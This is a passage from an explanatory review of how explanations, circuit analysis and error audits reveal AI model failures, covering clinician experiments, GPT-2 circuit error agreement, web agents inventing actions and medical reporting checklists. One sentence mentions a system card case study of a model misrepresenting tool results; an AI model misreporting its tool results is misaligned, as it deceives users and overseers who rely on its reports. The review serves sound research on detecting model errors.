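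The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by biased AI. In it, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. They were right 73.0% of the time without AI. They then saw advice from an ordinary model on three cases and from a deliberately biased model on another three. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image explanations.

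| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from biased advice by about two points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but explanations are unlikely to undo most of the harm.

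These explanations did show the fault. For patients over 80, for example, they highlighted areas of low bone density, although bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues' later experiments showed that it is hard to reveal unexpected shortcuts with explanation methods, but here the clinicians could see the evidence and most of the harm remained. Perhaps they didn't know what to make of a highlighted bone, or assumed that the model had detected something they had missed.

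Other experiments found that explanations did little to improve average accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but adding explanations did not significantly improve it further. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the last increase was not significant. Neither result settles whether people noticed more errors, because explanations could have opposite effects when the advice is right and when it is wrong, and these could cancel out in the average.

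### Why correct advice can't test this

Some of the experiments that favour explanations showed people only correct advice. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians chest X-rays with a correct diagnosis, and sometimes added arrows marking the relevant area. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among non-radiologists. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not significant.

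*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the AI's advice. Anything that made physicians trust the advice more, even a reassuring logo, would therefore have looked like an improvement in accuracy. The study also used only correct advice, which it acknowledges as a limitation.

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 medical images and is right on 80. A doctor gets an image right by following the model's answer when it is right or rejecting it when it is wrong.

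| Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct on the 80 films | Correct on the other 20 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Makes all advice more convincing | 90% | 90% | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| Also exposes errors | 90% | 40% | 72 | 12 | 84 |

A study that used only the 80 films would find the two explanations equally good, even though one of them makes doctors miss more of the model's errors.

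Researchers who include wrong advice also have to report the results for it separately, because the total doesn't show whether people notice errors. The merely convincing explanation raises the total from 62 to 74 because the model is usually right, so trusting it more usually leads to the right answer.

Gaube and colleagues gave physicians only correct advice because a few errors among only eight cases might have led them to dismiss the advice altogether. They acknowledge that physicians in their previous study often failed to reject inaccurate advice, and they call for tests of explanations that accompany wrong advice. The experiment also provides little evidence about saliency maps, because the arrows used as explanations came from a senior radiologist.

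### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

One recent experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did separate right from wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from scans and short descriptions. Some had no AI help. The others saw one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

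Radiologists were most accurate when they saw the model's step-by-step reasoning. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those without help. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

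Their own breakdown gives only partial support for this. It shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's (for the list, its top diagnosis):

| Output | Match when the model was right | Match when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The results are given as ranges because the researchers reported separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations. The three formats had fairly similar results when the model was right, but the list did much worse than the other two when the model was wrong. An experiment with only correct advice would have missed this difference.

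Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated far fewer wrong diagnoses from GPT-4 than those who saw the list, but about as many as those who saw the diagnosis alone. Their advantage over the diagnosis-only group therefore probably didn't come from catching more errors. One likely source is that GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also accepted GPT-4's right answers somewhat more often.

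The reasoning group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. However, they found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. There is also little evidence on errors, because the model was wrong on only four of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning helped these radiologists make better diagnoses, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped them catch more errors than a bare diagnosis.

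### Explanations that people can check

Results across medicine are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, includes 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Two studies also found that explanations helpfully lowered clinicians' trust when the AI's advice was wrong.

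*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found a hint of the same effect when it tested software that identifies genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. The explanations showed which areas of the face had influenced the classifier's prediction. When the prediction was wrong, users' confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. Both differences are in the right direction, but the estimates are very uncertain, and the pattern of accuracy was similar with and without explanations.

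A much larger positive result comes from *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 4,302 online workers classified written radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. This is good evidence that explanations can help people without medical training. But as in the invented example, the overall improvement could come from accepting more right answers rather than noticing more errors.

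*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* gives the clearest account of people catching errors. It interviewed radiologists about software that judges how far a cancer has spread. They used one type of explanation to check individual lesions and find local errors, but it didn't help them judge how the software had combined the lesions into an overall stage. They most trusted a different type, which resembled their own clinical reasoning. Interviews can't show how many errors radiologists would catch in practice, but these suggest that the most trusted explanation may not be the best one for finding errors.

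Sánchez suggests a reason why checking individual findings might work. A doctor can look at a spot that software flags on a scan and decide whether it matters, whereas judging a fluently written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This hypothesis, if correct, would explain why an explanation might be useful even if it isn't faithful, because the doctor checks the claim against the scan and doesn't need to know how the model reached it. A correct answer that relies on a shortcut would pass this kind of check.

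The check also works only for what the software has flagged. In another experiment Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it points to a type of error that marking the model's findings can't reveal, since the cancers it misses are left unmarked.

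## Whether circuits in language models account for errors

Researchers can test a circuit without human inspection, but the usual test averages over prompts that the model nearly always gets right, so a circuit can pass without reproducing the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured how often circuits reproduce those mistakes.

### Error agreement

Their main task is indirect object identification, the task in the Mary and John example. In one prompt, "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara". The researchers compared only the model's scores for the two names and counted the name with the higher score as its answer. By this measure, GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 prompts wrong.

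They then computed two figures for each circuit:

- correct agreement = the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives;
- error agreement = the share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit reproduces exactly.

The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. A single average would hide the second figure because the model errs on only 0.88% of prompts. The circuit agrees with the model on 98.8% of all prompts (0.9912 × 99.5% + 0.0088 × 15.2%), and reproducing every error would raise this only to 99.5%. The circuit also scores 0.956 on the usual test, where 1 means the average gap between the two names' scores is the same as in the full model.

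Zhang and colleagues also tested three methods that find circuits automatically:

| Circuit | How researchers find it | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Study the heads one group at a time | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | Remove each connection whose loss barely changes the output | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | Estimate each connection's effect from gradients and keep the largest | 99.1% | 41.7% |
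| Edge Pruning | Train a switch on every connection, with a penalty for leaving it on | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Only two answers are possible, so whenever a circuit failed to reproduce an error, it gave the right name. Choosing between the two names at random would have reproduced about half of the errors, more than any of these circuits did.

The figures depend on what replaces the activity in the rest of the model. The table's figures use averages over other sentences. When the researchers instead used activity from one other sentence, the hand-built circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors but only 91.2% of the right answers. EAP-IG's circuit reproduced the largest share of errors, 51.4%.

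The automated methods look for a circuit whose output probabilities match the full model's, whether the model is right or wrong. But the model got only 135 of the 13,000 prompts in the search wrong, so a circuit could match it very closely on average without reproducing its errors. In a separate experiment with ACDC, the researchers gave the errors half of the total weight. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors, but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers.

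### Tasks with more errors

Rarity does not fully explain the gap, which also appears on tasks where errors are common. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Google's small language model Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the questions in the circuit search wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Some circuits did reproduce errors about as well as successes. In another task, a very small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, choosing from 14 candidates, and gets 35% of the prompts wrong. The EAP-IG circuit for this task reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. Picking a candidate at random would reproduce only about 7% of the errors, so the circuit captured a lot about how the model fails, although it missed about a third of the right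 answers.

A small gap between correct agreement and error agreement can mean that a circuit reproduces successes almost as poorly as errors. The hand-built circuit for the same task had a correct agreement of 77.1% and an error agreement of 35.8%. When the researchers replaced activity in the rest of the model with activity from another prompt instead of averages, the gap shrank from 41 points to 8, mainly because correct agreement fell to 47.2%.

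### Whether the errors are only near-ties

Even a good circuit may have low error agreement with the full model. Suppose the model scores "Courtney" at 14.1 and "Sara" at 14.0. A circuit whose scores are off by 0.2 could easily reverse the order, even if it captures nearly everything the model does. If most errors are near-ties like this and most right answers are not, even a very good circuit will reproduce the right answers much more often than the errors.

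Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a right answer that the model had given by a margin within 0.1 of the error's. If near-ties alone explained the losses, a circuit should lose about as many of the paired right answers as of the errors.

| Task and circuit | Correct agreement, all prompts | Correct agreement, paired prompts | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, hand-built | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
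| Names, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Python, hand-built | 77.1% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| Python, EAP-IG | 65.6% | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B, 2% of connections | 80.0% | 46.7% | 54.9% |

Near-ties account for the entire gap for Llama on ARC-Challenge. On the name task, they account for roughly a third of the gap for the EAP-IG circuit and very little of it for the hand-built circuit. The gap on the name task stayed positive for every circuit and every kind of replacement, and the researchers matched 805 of the 884 errors. The comparison is less reliable for some other tasks, such as a subtraction task where they could match only 20 of 56 errors.

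The pairing doesn't rule out another simple explanation. A circuit might favour the right name slightly more than the full model does on every prompt, which would turn near-tied errors into right answers and leave near-tied right answers unchanged. The Edge Pruning circuits did favour the right name by a wider average margin than the full model. The hand-built circuit did not, but it could still have done so on the near-tied prompts. The researchers tried to repair the circuit to test this.

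### Restoring the missing heads

The repair added attention heads back to the hand-built circuit. Each addition was one head at one position in the sentence, such as the final word or the first mention of a name, which gave 3,574 possibilities. The search worked like this:

1. Use gradients to estimate which additions would help the circuit match the model's choices.
2. Try the most promising ones on 42,584 training prompts, singly and in groups.
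3. Keep whichever gives the best score. The score is error agreement, minus a penalty if correct agreement has fallen by more than half a point, minus a small charge for each addition.
4. Repeat, then remove any additions that turn out to be unnecessary.

The final version of the circuit had 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on correct answers. The circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 points and barely reflected the improvement on errors.

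Adding back any part of the model might raise error agreement, since the full model reproduces all of its own errors. Random additions with a similar structure did raise it, but only to between 17% and 41%. The researchers also tried leaving the circuit alone and adding a constant to the score of the repeated name, set so that it lost as many right answers as the 63 additions. This raised error agreement only to 20.4%, so a general bias towards the right name can't explain most of the missing errors.

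Other repairs did worse in this comparison. One replaced the rest of the model with activity typical of its errors. This raised error agreement, but a constant push towards the repeated name raised it at least as much. On ARC-Challenge, adding a fixed preference for certain answer letters raised one circuit's error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and also improved its correct agreement. Part of what that circuit lacked was apparently just a preference for particular letters.

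The successful repair made the circuit more than three times as large as the original, which had 26 heads, each at one position. The repaired circuit also lost 0.85 points of correct agreement on another 5,200 prompts, more than the researchers' limit of half a point.

### How "bone" led to the wrong name

In the hospital example, GPT-2 small and the repaired circuit both output "Courtney", but the original circuit outputs "Sara". Comparing the two circuits shows what the original left out.

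The restored heads add information about the object, "bone". This changes how the steering heads, which normally turn attention away from the repeated name, read that name. The heads that copy a name to the output then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

Zhang and colleagues checked this account on all 137 errors that the repair had recovered. When they inserted only the altered signal from the steering heads into the original circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name on 120 prompts. Next, they replaced the information that the restored heads had taken from the object with information from the same sentence with "snack" as the object. This brought back the right name on 107 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the steering heads' output fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the answer largely through the steering heads, but partly by another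 route. The experiment doesn't show which property of a bone makes the difference.

Some errors also depended on a second process. In a prompt about Vanessa and Katie, for example, five heads in the model's first layer change how it represents the correct name, "Katie", so that the copying heads retrieve it less easily. This change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while the same kind of change at any other position in the sentence reproduced none.

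Wang and colleagues set out to explain how the model finds the right name, not why it sometimes fails. But the traced errors pass through heads in their circuit, and those heads give the wrong name because they receive information that the circuit omits. An account of what the heads do should include what they respond to. Someone who wants a short explanation of the normal case could still reasonably prefer the 26 heads, as long as nobody presents them as an explanation of the model's behaviour in general.

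The repaired circuit still fails to reproduce 56 of the 225 errors, and nobody has traced those. Zhang and colleagues also regard error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test, since a circuit could produce the model's wrong answers by a different process.

### Why language models get sums wrong

Other researchers have tried to explain particular kinds of error. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Meta's language model Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that it relies on many neurons that each apply a rough rule, rather than on a general procedure like the one children learn at school. One neuron, for example, raises the scores of numbers between 150 and 180 when the answer to a subtraction falls in that range. No single rule picks out 158, but together the rules usually give it the highest score.

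To reduce noise, the researchers looked for the circuit using only sums that the model got right. The circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance on such sums, by a measure based on the score of the right answer. This result doesn't show whether the circuit also accounts for the model's errors, because the data contained none.

They examined the errors by comparing 50 sums the model got right with 50 it got wrong. More rule-following neurons applied to the sums it got wrong, which counts against the explanation that too few rules applied to the difficult sums. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly higher when the model was right, which fits better with the explanation that the rules supported the right answer too weakly when it was wrong. This could happen because some neurons failed to respond when they should have or because they gave the right number too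 little weight.

The difference was small, and even if the explanation is correct, it is incomplete. It suggests why 158 might get too little support, but not why the model would answer 156 instead of 148. To pass a test of error agreement, the circuit would have to produce the same wrong number as the model.

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) better explains a different failure, in which models miss a mistake in a sum. The researchers gave four small language models short problems with worked solutions and had them complete a statement about whether each solution was valid. Some solutions contained a mismatch, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers again used only prompts that the models had judged correctly. The circuits they found included attention heads that respond when the digits in the sum's result match those in the final answer,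 without checking the addition.

If that is how the models detect mistakes, they should accept a solution that repeats the same wrong number, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," and they mostly did. The researchers paired each flawed solution with a sound one and counted how often a model judged both correctly. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did so for about 60% of pairs when the two numbers in the flawed solution differed, but only 12% when both were the same wrong number. Replacing the activity of six of the digit-matching heads was enough to change its verdicts.

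All four models added perfectly when asked for the answer. They seem to miss repeated mistakes because the comparison happens in the middle layers, before the correct sum becomes available in later ones. When the researchers copied activity from layer 22 of Qwen back into layer 1, its accuracy on repeated mistakes rose by about 81 points, with no marked loss on the mismatches. Simply making the model more likely to report an error would not have worked, because it would then have rejected correct solutions too.

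This result complicates the case for studying failures, since the researchers found the circuit entirely from successes. A good account of how a model succeeds can evidently predict where it will fail. But they learned that their account was good by testing its prediction on failures. Their claim was also falsifiable, and Barez and colleagues note that recent work has urged the field to make such claims. The evidence covers small models and sums of two single-digit numbers, and larger models may well check arithmetic differently.

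### A paper that Karpathy didn't write

Lindsey and colleagues traced an error in a much larger model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model said it could not confidently name a paper.

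In their explanation, a group of internal features leads the model to decline a question. These features seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user. Other features, which respond to familiar names and topics, suppress them and so allow an answer. Unlike Batson's name, Karpathy's activated some of the familiarity features, even though the model apparently could not correctly name any of his papers.

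The researchers tested this in both directions. Suppressing the familiarity features in the Karpathy prompt eventually made the model decline to answer, and activating them in the Batson prompt made it invent an answer. Comparing a failure with a similar success made the explanation convincing, as it did with error groups.

The explanation has gaps, however. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The explanation also suggests that activating the features for unfamiliar names should make the model decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but it did not. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. That part helps explain why the model answered at all. They reasonably suggest that the model chose that particular paper because it was a plausible guess, but they don't explain the choice further.

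This case is also one of the successes they selected. Their success rate of about a quarter is for prompts in general, so it doesn't show how often the method can explain a wrong answer.

Anthropic has since made such methods part of its safety testing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes using the same kind of tracing, among other methods for examining the model's internals, to investigate specific behaviours. The case studies include misrepresented tool results and unexpected switches between languages. Investigations like these start from a failure somebody has already noticed, whereas most circuit studies start from a task the model does well.

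### Web agents that invent buttons

A study that starts from a failure may still not explain it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent, a language model that carries out a task step by step, on live websites. At each step, the agent had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, when it could have clicked a "Shop" link. Of the 2,071 actions in the study, 32.6% were not on the list the agent was given.

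The researchers could predict these errors and prevent many of them. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity before it had written anything distinguished invented actions from real ones with an AUC of 0.80. They also trained a classifier on activity at the point where the agent begins to name a page element, and used it to find a direction in that activity linked to invention. Steering the model along this direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and disrupted 7% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 actions, this would remove about 277 of 326 inventions and create about 47 new ones, leaving 96. (An action counts as valid if it is on the list, so a corrected action may still be a poor choice.)

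Steering can correct an error without revealing its cause. When the researchers rewrote the list of actions as numbered lines instead of the JSON data format, steering lost much of its effect. The direction they had found must have depended partly on how the page was presented, as well as on whatever makes the agent invent things.

Attempts to find the responsible components went worse. The best combination of changes, which strengthened every attention head in one layer and weakened the MLPs in three layers, fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. The researchers also disturbed components one at a time to try to cause the error. This did turn valid actions into invalid ones, but some of the results were gibberish, such as a long string of zeros, unlike the plausible search boxes that the agent invents by itself.

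This is difficult partly because the agent doesn't always rely on the same information. Scrambling the list of actions often changed its choice. But in about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the page element earlier and could recover the element's name from its own history instead of from the list. A fixed set of attention heads that reads the list couldn't account for both kinds of step.

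The tests that worked on the name task are also hard to apply here. Zhang and colleagues could change "bone" to "snack" and leave the rest of the sentence alone, but two web pages differ in almost everything, and each action changes what the agent sees next. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen, hoping it would invent one instead. It did so only 38% of the time, and after a single step the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

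## How to report failures

Nobody can yet explain why the web agents invent buttons, but researchers can count such failures, look for patterns in them and publish what they find. Medicine already has a procedure for this, and reporting rules that cover part of it.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues designed their 2022 audit for hospitals as well as developers, because a hospital that can't change a model can still change how its staff use it. The audit has five stages:

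1. Scoping. The auditors write down what the system is for, who will use it and what it should improve. They also name any outcome so bad that it should never happen.
2. Mapping. They trace the path of patients and data through the system and list what could go wrong along the way.
3. Collecting artefacts. They gather the test data, a description of the training data, the results of earlier tests and, if possible, the model itself.
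4. Testing. They look for errors and for patterns among them.
5. Reflection. They decide what to do, which could mean retraining the model, moving its threshold, having a doctor check certain cases or withdrawing the system.

The mapping stage uses failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering. For each possible failure, the auditors score how severe it would be, how often it might happen and how likely staff are to catch it in time. They combine the scores into a risk priority number. In the hip fracture audit, the auditors scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4 and left out the detection score because staff would have had trouble noticing most of the failures.

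Liu and colleagues warn against treating this number as a measure of safety. If auditors multiply the two scores, a failure that could kill someone (4) but happens at most once in six months (1) gets a 4, and so does a harmless one (1) that happens several times a day (4). The number is only meant to help auditors decide what to look at first. The list of scored failures also includes only those that somebody thought of, so the audit relies heavily on the testing stage, which has three parts.

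In exploratory error analysis, the auditors review the known errors, taking misses and false alarms separately. They look for common features and for surprises, such as an obvious fracture that the model missed. Comparing the errors with correctly classified cases helps. Saliency maps and clustering can also help, but Liu and colleagues consider them too weak to assess risk by themselves, which fits the results with planted shortcuts.

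Subgroup testing measures performance on particular kinds of cases. Some groups, such as those defined by age or sex, come from patient records. Experts choose others in advance for their importance to the task, such as films with chest drains, and auditors may find more through the error analysis. Many of these groups need new labels, and auditors can use the risk priority numbers to help decide which labels are worth paying for. Because the groups are often small and numerous, Liu and colleagues advise confirming any suspicious result in a larger sample.

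Adversarial testing means changing the input, or collecting especially difficult cases, to see how the model responds. As an example, Liu and colleagues cite the COVID-19 X-rays that DeGrave and colleagues edited. Adversarial testing can show that a feature causes errors, whereas the other two parts of the audit can only show that the feature is correlated with them.

Auditors rarely get access to a model's code. Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit without it by running new cases through the model and looking at its outputs. That is enough for behavioural tests and for methods such as SHAP, but not for Grad-CAM or circuit analysis, which require access to the model's internals. It is also unclear who should carry out the audits, since few clinicians have the training.

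### Rules that already require error analysis

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. Under item 19, authors should describe the results of any analysis of performance errors and how they identified the errors, or explain why they did no such analysis.

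An author can therefore comply with the guideline without examining any errors. Investigators also decide for themselves what counts as a performance error, and the guideline's examples don't include correct answers that relied on a shortcut.

The Checklist for AI in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) applies to imaging studies in general. According to *Predicting Surgical Difficulty in Rectal Cancer Surgery*, a 2025 review that used the current 44-item version, item 39 is "failure analysis of incorrectly classified cases". *Current Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence in MM Imaging*, a 2023 review of bone marrow cancer imaging, words the item the same way. This wording, too, leaves out correct answers that relied on shortcuts.

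### How often authors comply

Several reviews have measured how often authors report on errors. *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022) found that 38 of 41 trials had not analysed performance errors. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined trials published after CONSORT-AI. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined trials of systems that generate text or images, nearly all of them language models. In medical imaging, *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* (Bhandari, Scott and colleagues, 2023) applied CLAIM to studies of glioma, a type of brain tumour.

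| Review | Studies | What counted as compliance | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plana and colleagues | 41 randomised trials, up to October 2021 | Analysing performance errors | 7% |
| Bhandari and colleagues | 138 brain tumour studies, 2018–2021 | Accounting for failures with a confusion matrix | About 3% |
| Martindale and colleagues | 65 randomised trials, September 2020 to September 2022 | Meeting item 19, or the item not applying | 77% |
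| Ko and colleagues | 74 reports of generative AI trials, 2022 to April 2026 | Meeting every part of item 19 | 36.5% |

These figures don't establish that compliance among trials rose from 7% to 77% and then fell by half. Many of the trials that Plana and colleagues reviewed came out before CONSORT-AI existed. Martindale and colleagues counted a trial as compliant if item 19 didn't apply to it. Despite the 77%, they write that relatively few trials reported an analysis of errors.

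Suppose 20 of 100 trials report a full error analysis, 40 do not, and the item doesn't apply to the other 40. Martindale and colleagues' rule would give 60%. Ko and colleagues leave out trials to which an item doesn't apply, so their rule would give 20 out of 60, or 33%. A reviewer who thought the item applied to every trial would report 20%.

Ko and colleagues were also strict about what counted as an error analysis. Authors had to describe how they identified errors, which errors occurred, what these implied and how to reduce the risk. (Under their scoring questions, a report could apparently also pass by explaining why there was no analysis.)

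Bhandari and colleagues' figure of 3% is harder to interpret because authors can print a confusion matrix, a table that counts true and false positives and negatives, without studying individual errors. They can also study the errors without printing the table.

Reviewers who use the same checklist may score the same paper differently. In *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues, 2025), three people scored a set of papers on the CLAIM checklist. Their agreement was 0.58 at first and 0.80 after they discussed what the items meant, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

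Still, none of these reviews shows evidence that error analysis is routine. In the rectal cancer review, 34 studies left out failure analysis, which tied for the most often omitted item on the list.

It is unclear how much the checklists help. Brain tumour studies scored no better on CLAIM after it appeared than before, though Spaanderman and colleagues found that scores in their field rose over the years. In Ko and colleagues' review, the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI met more of its items overall than the others did (64.0% against 46.6%), but the two groups did not differ significantly on item 19. Nine reports are too few to settle the question. Journals could also do more. Martindale and colleagues found that only two of 52 journals required authors to use CONSORT-AI.

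Some authors may not know what to report. Martindale and colleagues had trouble working out what would count as an error by a therapy chatbot, beyond an obviously nonsensical reply. A trial of such a chatbot would have to define errors in advance, perhaps as advice that a panel of therapists judges harmful.

### Reporting on the explanations

CONSORT-AI item 19 and the CLAIM item on failure analysis concern a model's errors. A study that explains a model should also report how often its explanations fail. Zhou and colleagues propose seven guidelines for this in genomics, most of which would suit medical images too. They consider four of them compulsory, because these take little extra effort:

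- Use at least three explanation methods of different kinds, and report how far they agree.
- Compare the results with controls, such as random importance scores or maps of shuffled sequences.
- Choose a numerical measure of success before looking at the explanations.
- Report the spread of results over the whole test set, and state how any example was chosen and how typical it is.

The controls matter because a map can look successful by chance. If a binding site takes up a fifth of a sequence, random maps will put about a fifth of their highlighting on it, so a method that puts a quarter there is only slightly better than chance.

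Two more guidelines require further computation. Researchers should test faithfulness by masking the highlighted letters and comparing the effect with that of masking random ones. They should also repeat their tests under different conditions, for example on confident and unconfident predictions.

The last guideline is for laboratory experiments. Zhou and colleagues advise researchers to draw sequences at random from the whole range of importance scores, register the choice beforehand and publish every result, including the inconclusive ones. If researchers test only the most promising explanations, they won't learn how often the others were wrong.

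The advice about agreement is the least convincing. Zhou and colleagues recommend stopping if the methods strongly disagree, but in their own benchmark even the best pair agreed only weakly. Methods that agree may also share a fault. A faithfulness test seems a better basis for keeping or dropping a method than its agreement with other methods.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that circuit studies separate explanations of right predictions from explanations of wrong ones, which none of the seven guidelines recommends. Researchers should sort the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly, then report correct agreement and error agreement separately for every circuit they test. They should also state how many prompts are in each group, how large the circuit is and what replaced the activity in the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing a range of circuit sizes,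 because a gap between correct agreement and error agreement at one size may not appear at another.

They also suggest recording what the circuit does when it fails to reproduce the model's error. Suppose a model gets 100 multiple-choice questions wrong, and its circuit gives the same wrong answer on 55, the right answer on 35 and a different wrong answer on 10. The 35 right answers suggest that the circuit leaves out something that misled the model, while the 10 different wrong answers suggest that it makes mistakes of its own. Error agreement would be 55% regardless of how the other 45 answers were split between these two kinds.

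### An example of a report

An invented example shows how these recommendations could work together. A team runs an external test of its wrist-fracture classifier on 4,000 X-rays, of which 1,000 show a fracture. The classifier misses 80 fractures and raises 120 false alarms, so its accuracy is 95%.

The report begins by explaining how the team chose cases to examine. They drew 50 missed fractures and 50 false alarms at random, and matched each with a correctly classified film that had the same true label and came from a patient of similar age. Two radiologists described all 200 films without knowing which ones the classifier had got wrong. The films in the report's figures are the first ones drawn.

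The most striking difference was in how many films showed a plaster cast:

| | Errors with a cast | Matched correct answers with a cast |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy wrists | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Fractured wrists | 4 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

The classifier appears to treat a cast as a sign of a fracture, although a healthy wrist may be in a cast because a doctor suspected a fracture that later scans ruled out. Saliency maps highlighted the cast in 24 of the 30 false alarms that showed one, but also in four of the five matched films. The maps therefore support this explanation, but they don't show why the classifier got some of these films wrong and others right.

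The sample shows how many false alarms involve a cast, but not how often a cast leads to a false alarm, so the team checked all 3,000 healthy wrists for casts. The classifier raised a false alarm on 72 of the 360 wrists in casts (20%) and 48 of the 2,640 others (1.8%).

Next, the team removed the cast from the 30 false-alarm images, and the classifier changed its answer to "no fracture" on 21 of them. Removing a patch of the same size elsewhere changed only two answers. The team also removed the cast from the 21 images where the classifier had correctly detected a fracture and a cast was present, and a radiologist confirmed that each fracture was still visible. The classifier missed six of these fractures. Its original answers on those six were right but depended on the cast, so they count as failures.

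The classifier detected 394 fractures in casts. If the 21 edited films are typical, about 110 of those detections depended on the cast, which is more than the 80 fractures it missed. With so few edited films, the true number could be from about 55 to 195.

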